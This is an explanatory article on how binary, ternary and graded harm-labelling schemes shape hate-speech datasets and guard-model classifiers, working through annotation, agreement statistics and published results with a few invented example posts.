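# Binary, ternary and graded harm labels: how classification design shapes what safety datasets can capture

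## What are binary, ternary and graded harm labels, and how do they end up in a classifier?

A harm label is a short verdict on a text, such as hateful or not hateful, safe or unsafe, or level 3 on a scale that goes up to 4. Researchers and companies collect thousands of these labels from people or language models and use them to train classifiers, which are programs that label new texts in the same way. Social media platforms run classifiers on posts. AI developers run classifiers called guard models on users' prompts to a language model and on its answers.

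A labelling scheme is the set of answers an annotator may give about a text and the rules for choosing among them. A binary scheme has two possible answers, and a ternary scheme has three, such as hateful, offensive or neither. In a graded scheme, annotators rate how harmful the text is, using either ordered levels or a continuous score. Severity is how harmful people judge a text to be, which is distinct from the kind of harm it does and the number of people who object to it.

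### One post, from guideline to verdict

The invented post "More migrants arriving again. They don't want to work, and we pay for them" contains no slur or threat. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) discuss a similar statement, "the refugees will live off our money", which they call clearly generalising and maybe unfair, but not clearly hate speech.

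Before anyone labels the post, somebody has to write annotation guidelines, which are the definitions, rules and examples that annotators must follow. De Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) describe this process in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, which uses sentences from the forum Stormfront. They drafted guidelines based on earlier work, and three of them used the draft to label 1,144 sentences. They then discussed the results, revised the draft (adding a category for sentences that are hateful only in combination) and labelled another 1,018 sentences to see how well they now agreed. Under their final rule, a sentence is hate speech if it meets all three of these conditions: it is a deliberate attack, it targets a specific group of people, and it is motivated by aspects of the group's identity. However, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets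 in *Web(er) of Hate* and found that 23 report no definition at all.

Three annotators, A, B and C, apply the rule to the invented post. Migrants are a specific group and the post faults them as migrants, so the label depends on whether the post counts as an "attack". A and B label it "hateful" because they think calling a whole group work-shy is an attack. De Gibert and colleagues similarly put a sentence that calls Arabs crude in their hateful class. C reads the post as a complaint about public money and labels it "not hateful".

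Aggregation turns the three answers into one label. By majority vote, the post is hateful. Wang and colleagues counted 48 datasets that use a simple majority and 27 that bring in additional annotators; in eight, the annotators settle disputes in a meeting. Nine discard disputed texts, and the invented post would simply vanish from those, along with other ambiguous cases of the kind a classifier will later meet. (A soft label would keep the two-to-one split, as a training target of 0.67.)

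During training, the classifier receives the text of the post with the target 1, for hateful. An open call to burn down a refugee hostel also has the target 1. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until texts with the target 1 tend to score high and texts with the target 0 tend to score low. After training, the classifier gives any new post a score between 0 and 1.

Somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the system treats a text as harmful. Suppose a new post, worded much like the old one, scores 0.62. A platform would hide it if the threshold were 0.5 but leave it up if the threshold were 0.8. The score is closer to an estimate of how likely the label "hateful" is than to a measure of severity, because the training labels held no information about degree.

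### The same post under other schemes

If the three annotators had used a different scheme, the dataset would record the same post differently. The table shows four possibilities. The answers are invented, but a careful reader of the guidelines could give any of them.

| Scheme | A | B | C | Label after aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | hateful | hateful | not hateful | hateful |
| Ternary | hateful | offensive | offensive | offensive |
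| Hierarchical | background, offensive | background, offensive | background, offensive | background, offensive; target: migrants |
| Five-level (0–4) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 (the median) |

B's opinion of the post is the same in every row. B chose "hateful" when the only alternative was to label the post harmless, and switched to "offensive" when that label was available.

The hierarchical row follows a decision tree from *The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English* (Ljubešić, Fišer and Erjavec, 2019), which describes a collection of Facebook comments on migrants and on LGBT topics. Annotators first decide whether a comment attacks someone's background, such as religion or sexual orientation. If it does, they decide whether it has elements of violence. If it does not, they decide whether it attacks individuals or other groups, again with or without violence. If there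 is no such attack, they decide whether the comment is unacceptable for some other reason, such as swearing. The tree has six end points, and a separate menu records the target. All three annotators can agree here because none of them has to decide whether the post amounts to hate.

The five-level row follows the intensity scale that Sanguinetti, Poletto and colleagues use in *An Italian Twitter Corpus of Hate Speech against Immigrants*. Level 0 means no incitement. A level 1 tweet ascribes a bad quality to the group, as in one of the paper's examples, which says migrants show off their laziness. A level 2 tweet dehumanises the group or treats its basic rights as an unjust privilege. At level 3 the writer justifies or wishes for violence or discrimination, and at level 4 the writer calls for it and claims to be ready to join in. B sees a slur on migrants' character and gives a 1, while A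 reads "we pay for them" as a complaint about undeserved privilege and gives a 2. C, who saw no hate speech, must give a 0, because levels 1 to 4 are reserved for tweets the annotator has already called hateful. With three different scores there is no majority, so the dataset's makers need a median, a mean or a fourth opinion.

Wang and colleagues class 34 of their 135 datasets as binary. Another 24 are multi-class, meaning that the annotator picks exactly one of three or more categories. Ternary schemes belong to this family. Only 4 are multi-label, which lets several categories apply to one text. The largest family, with 54 datasets, is hierarchical. In the 7 parallel datasets, annotators answer several independent questions about each text. One of these has separate answers for directness, type of hostility, target, group and sentiment. The few other datasets either fit none of these families,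 such as those in which annotators mark single words, or do not report their scheme.

Most hierarchical datasets still start with a binary label. In 43 of the 54, the first question is yes/no, and the finer categories come only after it. Together with the 34 plain binary datasets, that makes 77, or 57 percent of the survey, in which annotators first make a binary choice. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019), a research competition on tweets about immigrants and women, was structured this way. Its first subtask was to detect hate speech, and its second was to identify aggressiveness and whether the target was an individual or a group. Teams submitted 108 runs for the first subtask and 70 for the second.

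The survey has no family for graded schemes, but some of the datasets it covers do include graded answers. Ross and colleagues asked for a rating of offensiveness from 1 to 6 alongside their yes/no questions, and the survey lists their dataset as binary. It lists the Italian corpus, which has five levels of intensity, as hierarchical. The count therefore reflects each dataset's main question fairly well but can miss the scales used alongside it.

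### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, 10 of them labeled "hateful". The classifier flags 12 posts, including 6 of those 10. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are labeled hateful, here 6/12, or 0.50. Recall is the share of posts labeled hateful that the classifier flags, here 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Here it is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55.

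Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 90 percent in this example, but a program that never flags anything would also reach 90 percent. Macro-F1 avoids this problem by taking the plain average of each class's F1, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The classifier has an F1 of 0.55 on hateful posts and 0.94 on the others, for a macro-F1 of 0.74. The program that never flags anything gets 0 and 0.95, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. Real datasets can be similarly lopsided. De Gibert and colleagues ended up with 1,119 hateful sentences and 8,537 that were not, so calling everything harmless would be right 88 percent of the time.

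All of these figures measure agreement with the aggregated label, which is treated as the truth. A classifier that flags the invented post about migrants is scored as correct because B sided with A, but if B had wavered, the same output would count as a false alarm.

They also depend on the threshold. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Most public test sets require a binary answer, so the model has a strict mode that counts "controversial" as unsafe and a loose mode that counts it as safe. For one of the languages in RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the version with 4 billion parameters had an F1 of 91.6 (out of 100) in strict mode and 73.8 in loose mode. The model is the same in both modes, so the gap of almost 18 points reflects how well each mode matches the test set's own boundary between safe and unsafe.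 The report's averages use whichever mode did better on each test set, so a developer who must pick one mode in advance may get lower scores.

### Scoring the annotators

Ross and colleagues treat label reliability as an upper bound on a classifier's expected performance, so dataset papers usually report how far the annotators agreed. Raw agreement, like accuracy, can be high simply because one label is rare. If two annotators each call 10 posts in 100 hateful, and coincide on 5 of them, they agree on 90 of the 100 posts. But two people who each labeled 10 percent of posts hateful at random would be expected to agree on 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.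 De Gibert and colleagues had raw agreement of about 91 percent in both of their annotation rounds, with average kappas of 0.61 and 0.63.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if the answers were unrelated to the texts. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a yes/no case in which two observers judge ten items and differ on four, so Do is 0.40. Their twenty answers contain 14 zeros and 6 ones, and two answers drawn at random from that pool would differ 44 percent of the time, so De is about 0.44. Alpha is therefore only 0.095, even though the observers agreed on six of the ten items. Ross and colleagues cite Krippendorff's rule of thumb that content analysis needs an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Alpha for their own participants was between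 0.18 and 0.29.

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers, and it has different forms for different kinds of scale. The nominal form treats answers as unordered categories, so any two different answers count as complete disagreement. The ordinal form treats answers as ranks and weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two ranks. That distance depends on how many of the answers given lie between them.

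For example, two annotators rate six posts as none, mild or severe. In both versions below, they agree on four posts and differ on two, and each level occurs four times across their twelve ratings.

| | Near misses | Far misses |
|---|---|---|
| The two disagreements | none against mild, twice | none against severe, twice |
| Nominal alpha | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.77 | 0.08 |

With these frequencies, neighbouring levels are 4 apart and the two ends are 8 apart. The squared distances are 16 and 64, so a disagreement between none and severe counts four times as much as one between none and mild. The nominal form gives the same result for both versions.

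Reducing the scheme to two categories changes alpha for the same near-miss answers. Merging "mild" with "none" removes both disagreements and gives an alpha of 1.00, while merging it with "severe" keeps both and lowers alpha to 0.31. The same twelve judgments of six posts can therefore give an alpha of 1.00, 0.77, 0.54 or 0.31, depending on the scheme and the formula. This means that agreement figures from a binary dataset and a graded one are not directly comparable, and neither are nominal and ordinal figures from the same dataset.

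Treating labels as ordinal instead of nominal can raise a dataset's alpha above the 0.80 threshold. In Krippendorff's larger example, with four observers and five values, the same ratings give 0.743 as nominal data and 0.815 as ordinal data. Ljubešić and colleagues report both forms of alpha for their six types of comment. On migrants, alpha rises from 0.499 to 0.595 in Slovene and from 0.436 to 0.516 in English, though even the ordinal figures are below 0.66. They take the rise as a sign that the types have an order, which is reasonable, since ordinal alpha is higher than nominal alpha when most disagreements are between neighbouring types.

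Sanguinetti and colleagues' expert annotators reached a kappa of 0.45 on whether a tweet was hate speech, but only 0.21 on its intensity, which they rated on a five-level scale. Some of the drop probably comes from the formula, because standard kappa is nominal and counts a disagreement between 1 and 2 as heavily as one between 0 and 4. The scale surely contributed too, since Sanguinetti and colleagues themselves call its guidelines ambiguous. Without an ordinal agreement figure for the same tweets, we can't tell how much of the drop is due to the scale.

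## What information is lost when harm is sorted into two or three boxes?

Annotators A, B and C split two to one over the post about migrants who "don't want to work". They may have disagreed about how harmful the post is, or only about how harmful a post must be to count as hateful.

The simplest model of labelling allows only the second kind of disagreement. Every text has a single number for its severity, and every annotator has a threshold. An annotator answers "hateful" if the severity is above their threshold and "not hateful" if it is below. Statisticians have long used this model for exam questions and survey answers. *The Polyserial Correlation Coefficient* (Olsson, Drasgow and Dorans, 1982) treats a categorical variable as a "coarse-grained measurement" of a continuous one that nobody observes directly.

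### Six texts and three thresholds

The table applies the model to six invented texts, with severities on an invented scale from 0 to 10. The thresholds are 2 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C. A label of 1 means "hateful".

| Text | Severity | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question about the cost of asylum housing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Joke about migrants' accents | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
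| 3. "They don't want to work, and we pay for them" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Comparison of migrants to vermin | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Hope that a refugee hostel burns down | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Call to burn down the hostel tonight | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The annotators perceive identical severities, yet they disagree on texts 2 and 3. A and C agree on four of the six texts, which gives a Cohen's kappa of just 0.33. A reader who saw only this figure might conclude that A and C understand the texts differently, when they simply set different thresholds.

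If A, B and C disagree only because their thresholds differ, B marks everything that C marks, and A marks everything that B marks. If C marked a text that A did not, a difference in thresholds could not explain the disagreement.

The majority label always matches B's answer, because B has the middle threshold. The dataset therefore has a threshold of 4, although nobody chose that number. If another annotator like C had replaced A, the middle threshold would be 6 and the post about work would be labeled not hateful.

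After the vote, texts 3 to 6 are indistinguishable by label. The complaint about work has the same label as the call to arson, which is five points higher, and the opposite label to the joke about accents, which is two points lower. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) describes the same distortion with four people on a psychological scale. A split at the median makes the two lower people identical and the two upper people identical. The two in the middle, who had the closest scores, now differ as much as the two at the extremes.

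Six texts form 15 pairs, and the binary labels rank 8 of them by severity. A ternary scheme with cuts at 4 and 7.5 would label texts 3 and 4 offensive and texts 5 and 6 hateful, which ranks 12 pairs. Keeping the individual votes would also rank 12, but texts 4, 5 and 6 would stay tied because nobody's threshold is above 6.

Annotators often choose neighbouring labels for the same text. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts with three labels: hate speech, offensive and normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7 percent of the 15,383 training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, every annotator chose either "hate speech" or "offensive". Annotators may have different thresholds for hate speech, as the paper suggests, or they may share a threshold and sometimes misjudge severity, since a small misjudgment can change the label of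 a post near the line. Checking whether the same annotators are consistently stricter would better test whether their thresholds differ.

### How closely a label tracks severity

The correlation between severity and label is one measure of how much information a labeling scheme preserves. It is easy to derive if severity has a normal distribution.

Let severity S have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label L is 1 if S is above a cut point z, and 0 otherwise. If a share p of texts is above the cut, L has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p).

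Because S averages 0, its covariance with L is simply the average of S × L. That product is 0 for unmarked texts and equals S for marked ones, so its average is the integral of sφ(s) from z upwards, where φ is the normal density. The slope of φ at any point s is −sφ(s), so the integral comes to φ(z). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, 1 and √(p(1 − p)), gives the correlation:

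φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

For an even split, z is 0 and the correlation is 0.399 / 0.5, or 0.80. A cut one standard deviation above the mean marks 16 percent of texts, and the correlation is 0.242 / 0.365, or 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that the label accounts for 64 percent of the variation in severity with the even split and 44 percent with the higher cut.

A three-level label scored 0, 1 and 2 is the sum of two yes/no labels, one for each cut, so its covariance with the underlying variable is the sum of theirs. If that variable follows a standard normal distribution, cuts at −0.43 and 0.43 divide it into equal thirds. Each yes/no label's covariance equals the density at its cut, 0.364, and the two add up to 0.727. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.816, gives a correlation of 0.89 between the label and the variable. *Maximal point-polyserial correlation for non-normal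 random distributions* (Barbiero, 2024) gives 0.93 for four equal groups and 0.94 for five. The correlation stays below 0.98 for any number of equal groups, so most of the gain comes from the first few levels.

The loss also makes any relationship between severity and another variable, such as how upset readers are, look weaker. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated the effect for two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable evenly reduces the correlation to 0.24. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the relationship, a researcher needs 84 cases with the full scale and 133 after the split, an increase of 58 percent. If the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, the increase is about 130 percent. These numbers apply to statistical tests, and a classifier's need for training data may not grow at the same rate.

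In a small sample, binary labels can still show a stronger correlation than graded ones by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases with a true correlation of 0.30, and splitting one variable at the median raised the measured correlation in 2,430 of them. With 300 cases per sample, it did so in 434. A single small study in which binary labels do better than grades is therefore weak evidence for binary labels.

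### What the calculation assumes

Cohen called normality a "convenient fiction" and argued that departures from it matter little unless they are extreme. MacCallum and colleagues added that extreme skew is probably uncommon in social science data. Harmful text may be an exception, because many collections have mostly harmless posts and a thin tail of severe ones, which is roughly the shape of an exponential distribution.

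The table compares the two distributions. The figures for equal groups are Barbiero's, and the others were calculated using the same method. The last column shows how many randomly chosen pairs of texts the labels put in order. That number depends only on group size.

| Share of texts at each level, mildest first | Correlation if normal | Correlation if exponential | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
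| 50 / 50 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 80 / 20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 96 / 4 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 8% |
| Equal thirds | 0.89 | 0.78 | 67% |
| 80 / 16 / 4 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 33% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 64% |
| Equal fifths | 0.94 | 0.83 | 80% |

If severity is normally distributed, marking 20 percent of texts as harmful loses more information than splitting them in half. If severity is exponentially distributed, marking 20 percent loses less than an even split, and slightly less than sorting the texts into equal thirds. This is because most texts in an exponential distribution have nearly the same severity, so grouping them together loses little.

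The value of a third label also depends on how severity is distributed. Suppose a binary scheme marks 20 percent of texts as harmful. If severity is normally distributed, giving the worst 4 percent their own label raises the correlation between label and severity only from 0.70 to 0.71, while splitting the unmarked 80 percent in half raises it to 0.89. If severity is exponentially distributed, separating out the worst texts raises the correlation more. A moderator might prefer to separate them under either distribution, because correlation gives no extra weight to differences at the severe end, where mistakes can do the most damage.

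In the Stormfront dataset from de Gibert and colleagues, about 12 percent of sentences are labeled hateful. The correlation between label and severity would be 0.61 if severity were normally distributed and 0.78 if it were exponentially distributed. We can't tell from the binary labels which figure is closer, because they contain no information about how severity varies within each category.

The calculation also works only if severity is one-dimensional. If A cares most about threats and C about slurs, they will rank the same texts differently, and there is no single severity scale for the label to represent.

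It also assumes that annotators perceive severity without error. Real annotators are noisy, and splitting their grades adds further loss to the existing error. Cohen therefore calls it a misconception that crude measurements deserve only crude categories, a belief that leads some researchers to split their scales. If noisy grades have a correlation of 0.71 with true severity, splitting them in half lowers the correlation to 0.71 × 0.80, or 0.57.

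Noise and splitting together also depress agreement. Imagine two annotators who each mark half the texts, using the same threshold, and whose impressions of severity correlate at 0.80. Their kappa will be only 0.59. This follows from a formula that MacCallum and colleagues give for two normal variables split at their means, 2 × arcsin(r) / π, where r is the original correlation. (They also point out that Cohen used the wrong formula for this case.)

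### Moving the threshold later

Suppose a platform that used the six texts decides to remove only those with severity scores above 7.5. It can use the scores to reclassify texts 3 and 4 without anyone rereading them, but the majority labels alone mark four texts as 1 and don't show which two to release.

With binary labels, the strictness of the standard for harm is fixed when the data is labelled. Loosening it later means rereading everything marked harmful, which is 1,119 sentences in the Stormfront dataset, and tightening it means rereading the 8,537 marked harmless.

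A ternary scheme offers two possible thresholds, depending on whether the middle label counts as harmful. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes use its "controversial" label this way. A five-level scheme offers four thresholds. Even in a graded dataset, placing a new threshold inside a level requires more labelling.

Developers can also adjust the threshold on a classifier's score, but this is a poor substitute for graded labels because a score learned from binary labels does not measure severity. The classifier may give both the vermin comparison and the call to arson a score of 0.99 because both are almost certain to be hateful.

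*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models under three safety standards. Its test set, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, which annotators sorted into five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict standard treats only benign texts as safe. The moderate standard also allows the low tier, and the loose standard allows the moderate tier as well. For models that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", Ding, Li and colleagues converted the model's preference between the two words into a score and chose a separate threshold for each standard.

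WildGuard, one of these models, had an F1 of 78.8 on prompts under the strict standard and 59.2 under the loose one. Part of the drop comes from the share of texts that count as unsafe, which is half under the strict standard and a quarter under the loose one. A program that flagged everything would drop from 66.7 to 40.0 for that reason alone.

The results for responses are harder to explain away. WildGuard's F1 was 66.67 under the strict standard and 54.55 under the moderate one, exactly what it would get by flagging everything. Its F1 was higher, at 74.6, under the loose standard, where a high F1 is harder to get. Apparently its score was useful for identifying the more severe responses but little use for separating mildly harmful ones from benign ones.

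Ding and colleagues trained their own model, FlexGuard, to give a severity score from 0 to 100. With a different threshold for each standard, it had F1 scores on prompts of 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3, from the strictest standard to the loosest. FlexGuard had an advantage on this test because its training scores came from a rubric with the same five tiers.

### When a yes/no label is enough

Much of this loss may not matter if the threshold never moves. A platform either keeps a post or removes it, and a chatbot either answers or refuses. If annotators apply the platform's own threshold, their yes/no labels are enough to make that decision. Knowing that a banned post scores 7 rather than 9 for harm would make no difference unless the platform reviews the worst posts first or treats some mistakes as more serious than others.

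Most of the statistical case against splitting a scale into categories comes from research that aims to measure relationships between variables. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, accepts that decisions require categories but argues against using them in the analysis, where they are unnecessary. A platform that only needs to make a decision can therefore reasonably ask for a category.

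FlexGuard's advantage is also smaller on tests where the threshold is fixed. On public test sets with fixed binary labels, its average F1 was 84.0 for prompts and 88.3 for responses, compared with 82.8 and 86.4 for GuardReasoner, a model that gives safe/unsafe verdicts. The models differ in other ways, so even this gap of one or two points may not be due to the grades.

Binary labels can also be cheaper, and *Quick powerful tests with grouped data* shows that coarse categories may be the better choice when they greatly reduce the cost of each observation. By Cohen's figures, an even split requires 58 percent more cases, so binary labelling saves money if each yes/no answer costs less than about 63 percent as much as a grade. If only 16 percent of texts are above the threshold, each answer must cost less than about 43 percent as much.

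Noise can also favour binary labels, if finer scales make annotators less accurate. Cohen's argument about noise assumes that researchers collect grades and then split them, so the error is the same before and after. But annotators may make fewer mistakes when answering a yes/no question than when choosing among five levels. By the normal calculation, five equal levels lose their advantage over an even binary split if the harder task lowers the correlation between annotators' impressions and true severity by more than about 15 percent. The low agreement on intensity that Sanguinetti and colleagues reported suggests that this could happen. When individual answers are very noisy, collecting more of them may help more than using a finer scale. *The metric quality of ordered categorical data* proves that the average of many coarse ratings approaches the quality of a fine scale.

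Ding and colleagues used binary labels to correct their graded scores. A language model had scored the training texts from 0 to 100, and some of its scores contradicted the original human labels. They rescaled the scores so that texts labelled safe fell between 0 and 40 and texts labelled unsafe between 40 and 100. In a check on 1,000 texts, this raised the model's agreement with human annotators from 69.9 to 72.1 percent on prompts and from 63.2 to 65.1 percent on responses. The gains are small, but the two other language models they tried also improved, so the binary labels evidently contained some information that the original scores lacked.

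A binary scheme also makes sense if harm comes in two kinds. For example, whether a post contains a named person's home address is hardly a matter of degree. MacCallum and colleagues accept that some psychological traits may divide people into distinct types, but want researchers to test for such types instead of assuming them. De Gibert and colleagues' definition of hate speech seems to describe a distinct kind, since a sentence either meets its three conditions or does not, but applying it can involve a question of degree. A, B and C agreed that the post about migrants was aimed at a group but split over whether it was harsh enough to be an "attack".

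## What does a middle category mean?

Under the ternary scheme, B and C both labelled the post about migrants "offensive", but they may have meant different things. B, who chose "hateful" under the binary scheme, may see the post as mildly hateful, while C may see it as unpleasant but not hateful. Another annotator might choose the middle label because one platform would remove the post and another would leave it up. A middle label can therefore mean that a post is less harmful, that it is harmful in a different way, or that platform policies differ on it.

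### Less harm

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the levels behind OpenAI's moderation classifier. For hate, level 0 covers neutral mentions of a group and hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it. Level 1 covers derogatory stereotypes, and level 2 covers threats and calls for violence. The post about migrants who "don't want to work" would probably be at level 1 and the call to burn down the hostel at level 2. OpenAI treats both levels as undesired, but a looser platform could allow level 1 without relabelling anything.

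Even these levels reflect more than severity. For violence, level 1 covers threats and support for violence, while level 2 covers extremely graphic content, arguably a different kind of harm. For sexual content, the levels depend on whether the acts would be illegal and whether minors are involved.

One scheme's middle level may also be another's top level. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a multilingual moderation classifier, has two levels of hate that match OpenAI's levels 1 and 2. But it maps OpenAI's categories for general sexual content and sexual content involving minors both to the upper of its two levels.

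### A different kind of harm

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) used a middle label to keep rude language out of the hate class. They drew about 25,000 tweets containing words from Hatebase, a lexicon of terms that internet users had reported as hate speech. Crowd workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers defined hate speech for the workers as language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to demean, humiliate or insult its members, and warned them that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

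The categories were mutually exclusive because the study was about the line between them. Davidson and colleagues argued that earlier datasets defined hate speech so broadly that they wrongly counted many people as hate speakers, such as people quoting rap lyrics and teenagers using slurs while playing video games. The words "but not hate speech" force the annotator to decide whether a rude tweet is also hateful.

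Because each tweet gets only one label, the dataset loses information about tweets that are both hateful and offensive. If a tweet swears at migrants and calls them vermin, the correct label is "hate speech", and the dataset doesn't record the swearing. A politely worded tweet saying that migrants are subhuman gets the same label. Workers may label a tweet that demeans women in everyday slang "offensive", which also marks it as *not* hate speech. This seems to have happened often, since the workers tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive.

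By majority vote, 5 percent of the tweets were hate speech, 76 percent were offensive and about 17 percent were neither. The final classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was only 0.44 and its recall 0.61. It labelled just 5 percent of the offensive tweets as hate speech, but offensive tweets were so common that this produced roughly 940 false alarms, compared with about 760 hateful tweets correctly identified. The classifier also relied heavily on particular words. It assigned the highest probability of hate speech to tweets with several racist or homophobic slurs, and the hateful tweets it labelled "neither" tended to contain no slurs or swearing.

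Davidson and colleagues introduce offensive language as different in kind from hate speech, yet when they discuss errors they describe the classifier as biased towards "less hateful or offensive" labels. That wording implies that the three categories are steps on a scale. Anyone who later scores them 0, 1 and 2 makes the same assumption and counts a rude joke between friends as halfway to hate speech.

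### Labelling tone and content separately

A scheme can avoid the forced choice by having annotators label tone and content separately. The communication scholar Patrícia Rossini distinguishes incivility, a rude or dismissive tone, from intolerance, content that attacks people's rights, identities or pluralism. A rude argument about tax policy is uncivil but tolerant. The post about migrants stereotypes a group without using rude words, so an annotator could label it civil and intolerant.

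*It's Not Just Hate* (Bianchi, Hills and colleagues, 2022) applied this distinction to 40,136 tweets from the United States and the United Kingdom about immigration. Four of its labels describe incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two describe intolerance (discrimination and hostility). A tweet can have any combination of them. Ten trained students labelled the tweets and met to settle every disagreement. About 18,000 tweets received at least one label, and these had nearly two each on average, which a scheme with mutually exclusive categories could not have recorded.

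Bianchi and colleagues' best classifier had a macro-F1 of 0.77 on held-out tweets from the same dataset. For tests with binary labels, they counted a tweet as hateful if the classifier predicted either kind of intolerance, or intolerance in general. On tweets from SemEval-2019 Task 5, their models had macro-F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.52 for a model trained on that competition's data. On 421 artificial test sentences about immigrants, their best model had an accuracy of 0.71, the same as an earlier model trained on Davidson and colleagues' three labels.

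These results show that models can learn the six labels and that the labels transfer to other tests. They don't show that six labels are better than one, because nobody trained a model on the same tweets with a single hate label. The advantage on the SemEval tweets could come from the 34,115 training tweets or the careful annotation. The labels also give little information about severity, because "Hostility" combines four original labels that were too rare to use separately, including dehumanisation and serious threats.

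*Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It adds separate yes/no labels for incivility and intolerance to 2,030 memes from Hateful Memes, a dataset with a binary hateful/not hateful label. The Hateful Memes team had rejected a hateful/offensive/normal scheme because they found the line between hateful and offensive "murky". Annotators do often disagree about that line, as HateXplain's did.

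Half of the memes were civil and tolerant, and 31 percent were uncivil and intolerant. Another 13 percent were uncivil but tolerant, and 6 percent were civil but intolerant. Tone and content usually matched, but a single label for both would misdescribe about one meme in five.

The original "hateful" label mostly marked intolerance, matching the intolerance label on 89 percent of memes and the incivility label on 80 percent. It was applied to 92 percent of the 208 memes with racist content, but to 35 percent of the 63 memes that were intolerant of political positions. This difference follows from the original definition, which covers characteristics such as race, religion and disability but not political views.

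Herrmann and colleagues then trained two models that process images and text. The table shows weighted F1, which is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. "Own scheme" means a model learned either the hateful label or the two new labels, whichever it was tested on. "Joint" means it learned all three.

| Label to predict | LLaVA, own scheme | LLaVA, joint | Qwen2.5-VL, own scheme | Qwen2.5-VL, joint |
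|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Uncivil | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Intolerant | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Joint training looks better in every row, but the test set had only 407 memes, and repeated runs were less favourable. Over five runs on the validation memes, joint training raised LLaVA's average accuracy on hatefulness from 0.64 to 0.73, made no difference on incivility, and slightly lowered accuracy on intolerance. For Qwen2.5-VL, average accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.77 on incivility and from 0.76 to 0.69 on intolerance, although that model's results varied a lot between runs. The gain on the hateful label is therefore the more credible one, at least for LLaVA.

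The models trained on the new labels also had lower miss rates and higher false alarm rates. LLaVA trained on the hateful label missed 75 percent of hateful memes and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Trained on the new labels, it missed 52 percent of intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the rest. Qwen2.5-VL's misses fell from 58 to 36 percent, while its false alarms rose from 4 to 9 percent. Herrmann and colleagues present this as a benefit of finer labels. But lowering the threshold of a model trained on the hateful label would also reduce misses and increase false alarms, and they did not test this.

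The results on tone are easier to interpret. Models trained on only the hateful label predicted incivility with F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.70, compared with 0.77 and 0.76 for models trained on the new labels. They predicted intolerance about as well or better (0.72 and 0.78, compared with 0.73 and 0.74). One would expect this if the hateful label contains most of the information about intolerance and much less about tone.

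Labels can also separate the speaker's intent, such as trolling or intimidation, from the harm a post might do. In *When Words Wear Masks*, Singhal and Joshi (2026) labelled 3,296 posts for each, and their best models had macro-F1 scores of 0.90 on intent and 0.83 on impact. However, they collected only hateful posts, so a classifier cannot learn from their labels to distinguish hateful posts from other posts.

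### Harm on which policies disagree

Some guard models use a middle label for texts that one operator would block and another would allow. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) gave annotators the label "Needs Caution" for ambiguous conversations between people and language models. They then trained two versions of the same guard model, treating "Needs Caution" as unsafe for the defensive version and as safe for the permissive one.

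The permissive version had a higher F1 on OpenAI's moderation set (0.77 versus 0.68), while the defensive version had a higher F1 on the Aegis test set (0.85 versus 0.76). But the two versions were almost equally good at ranking texts from safe to unsafe, so changing the meaning of the middle label had mainly moved the threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 0.844 and 0.847 on OpenAI's set and 0.941 for both versions on Aegis.

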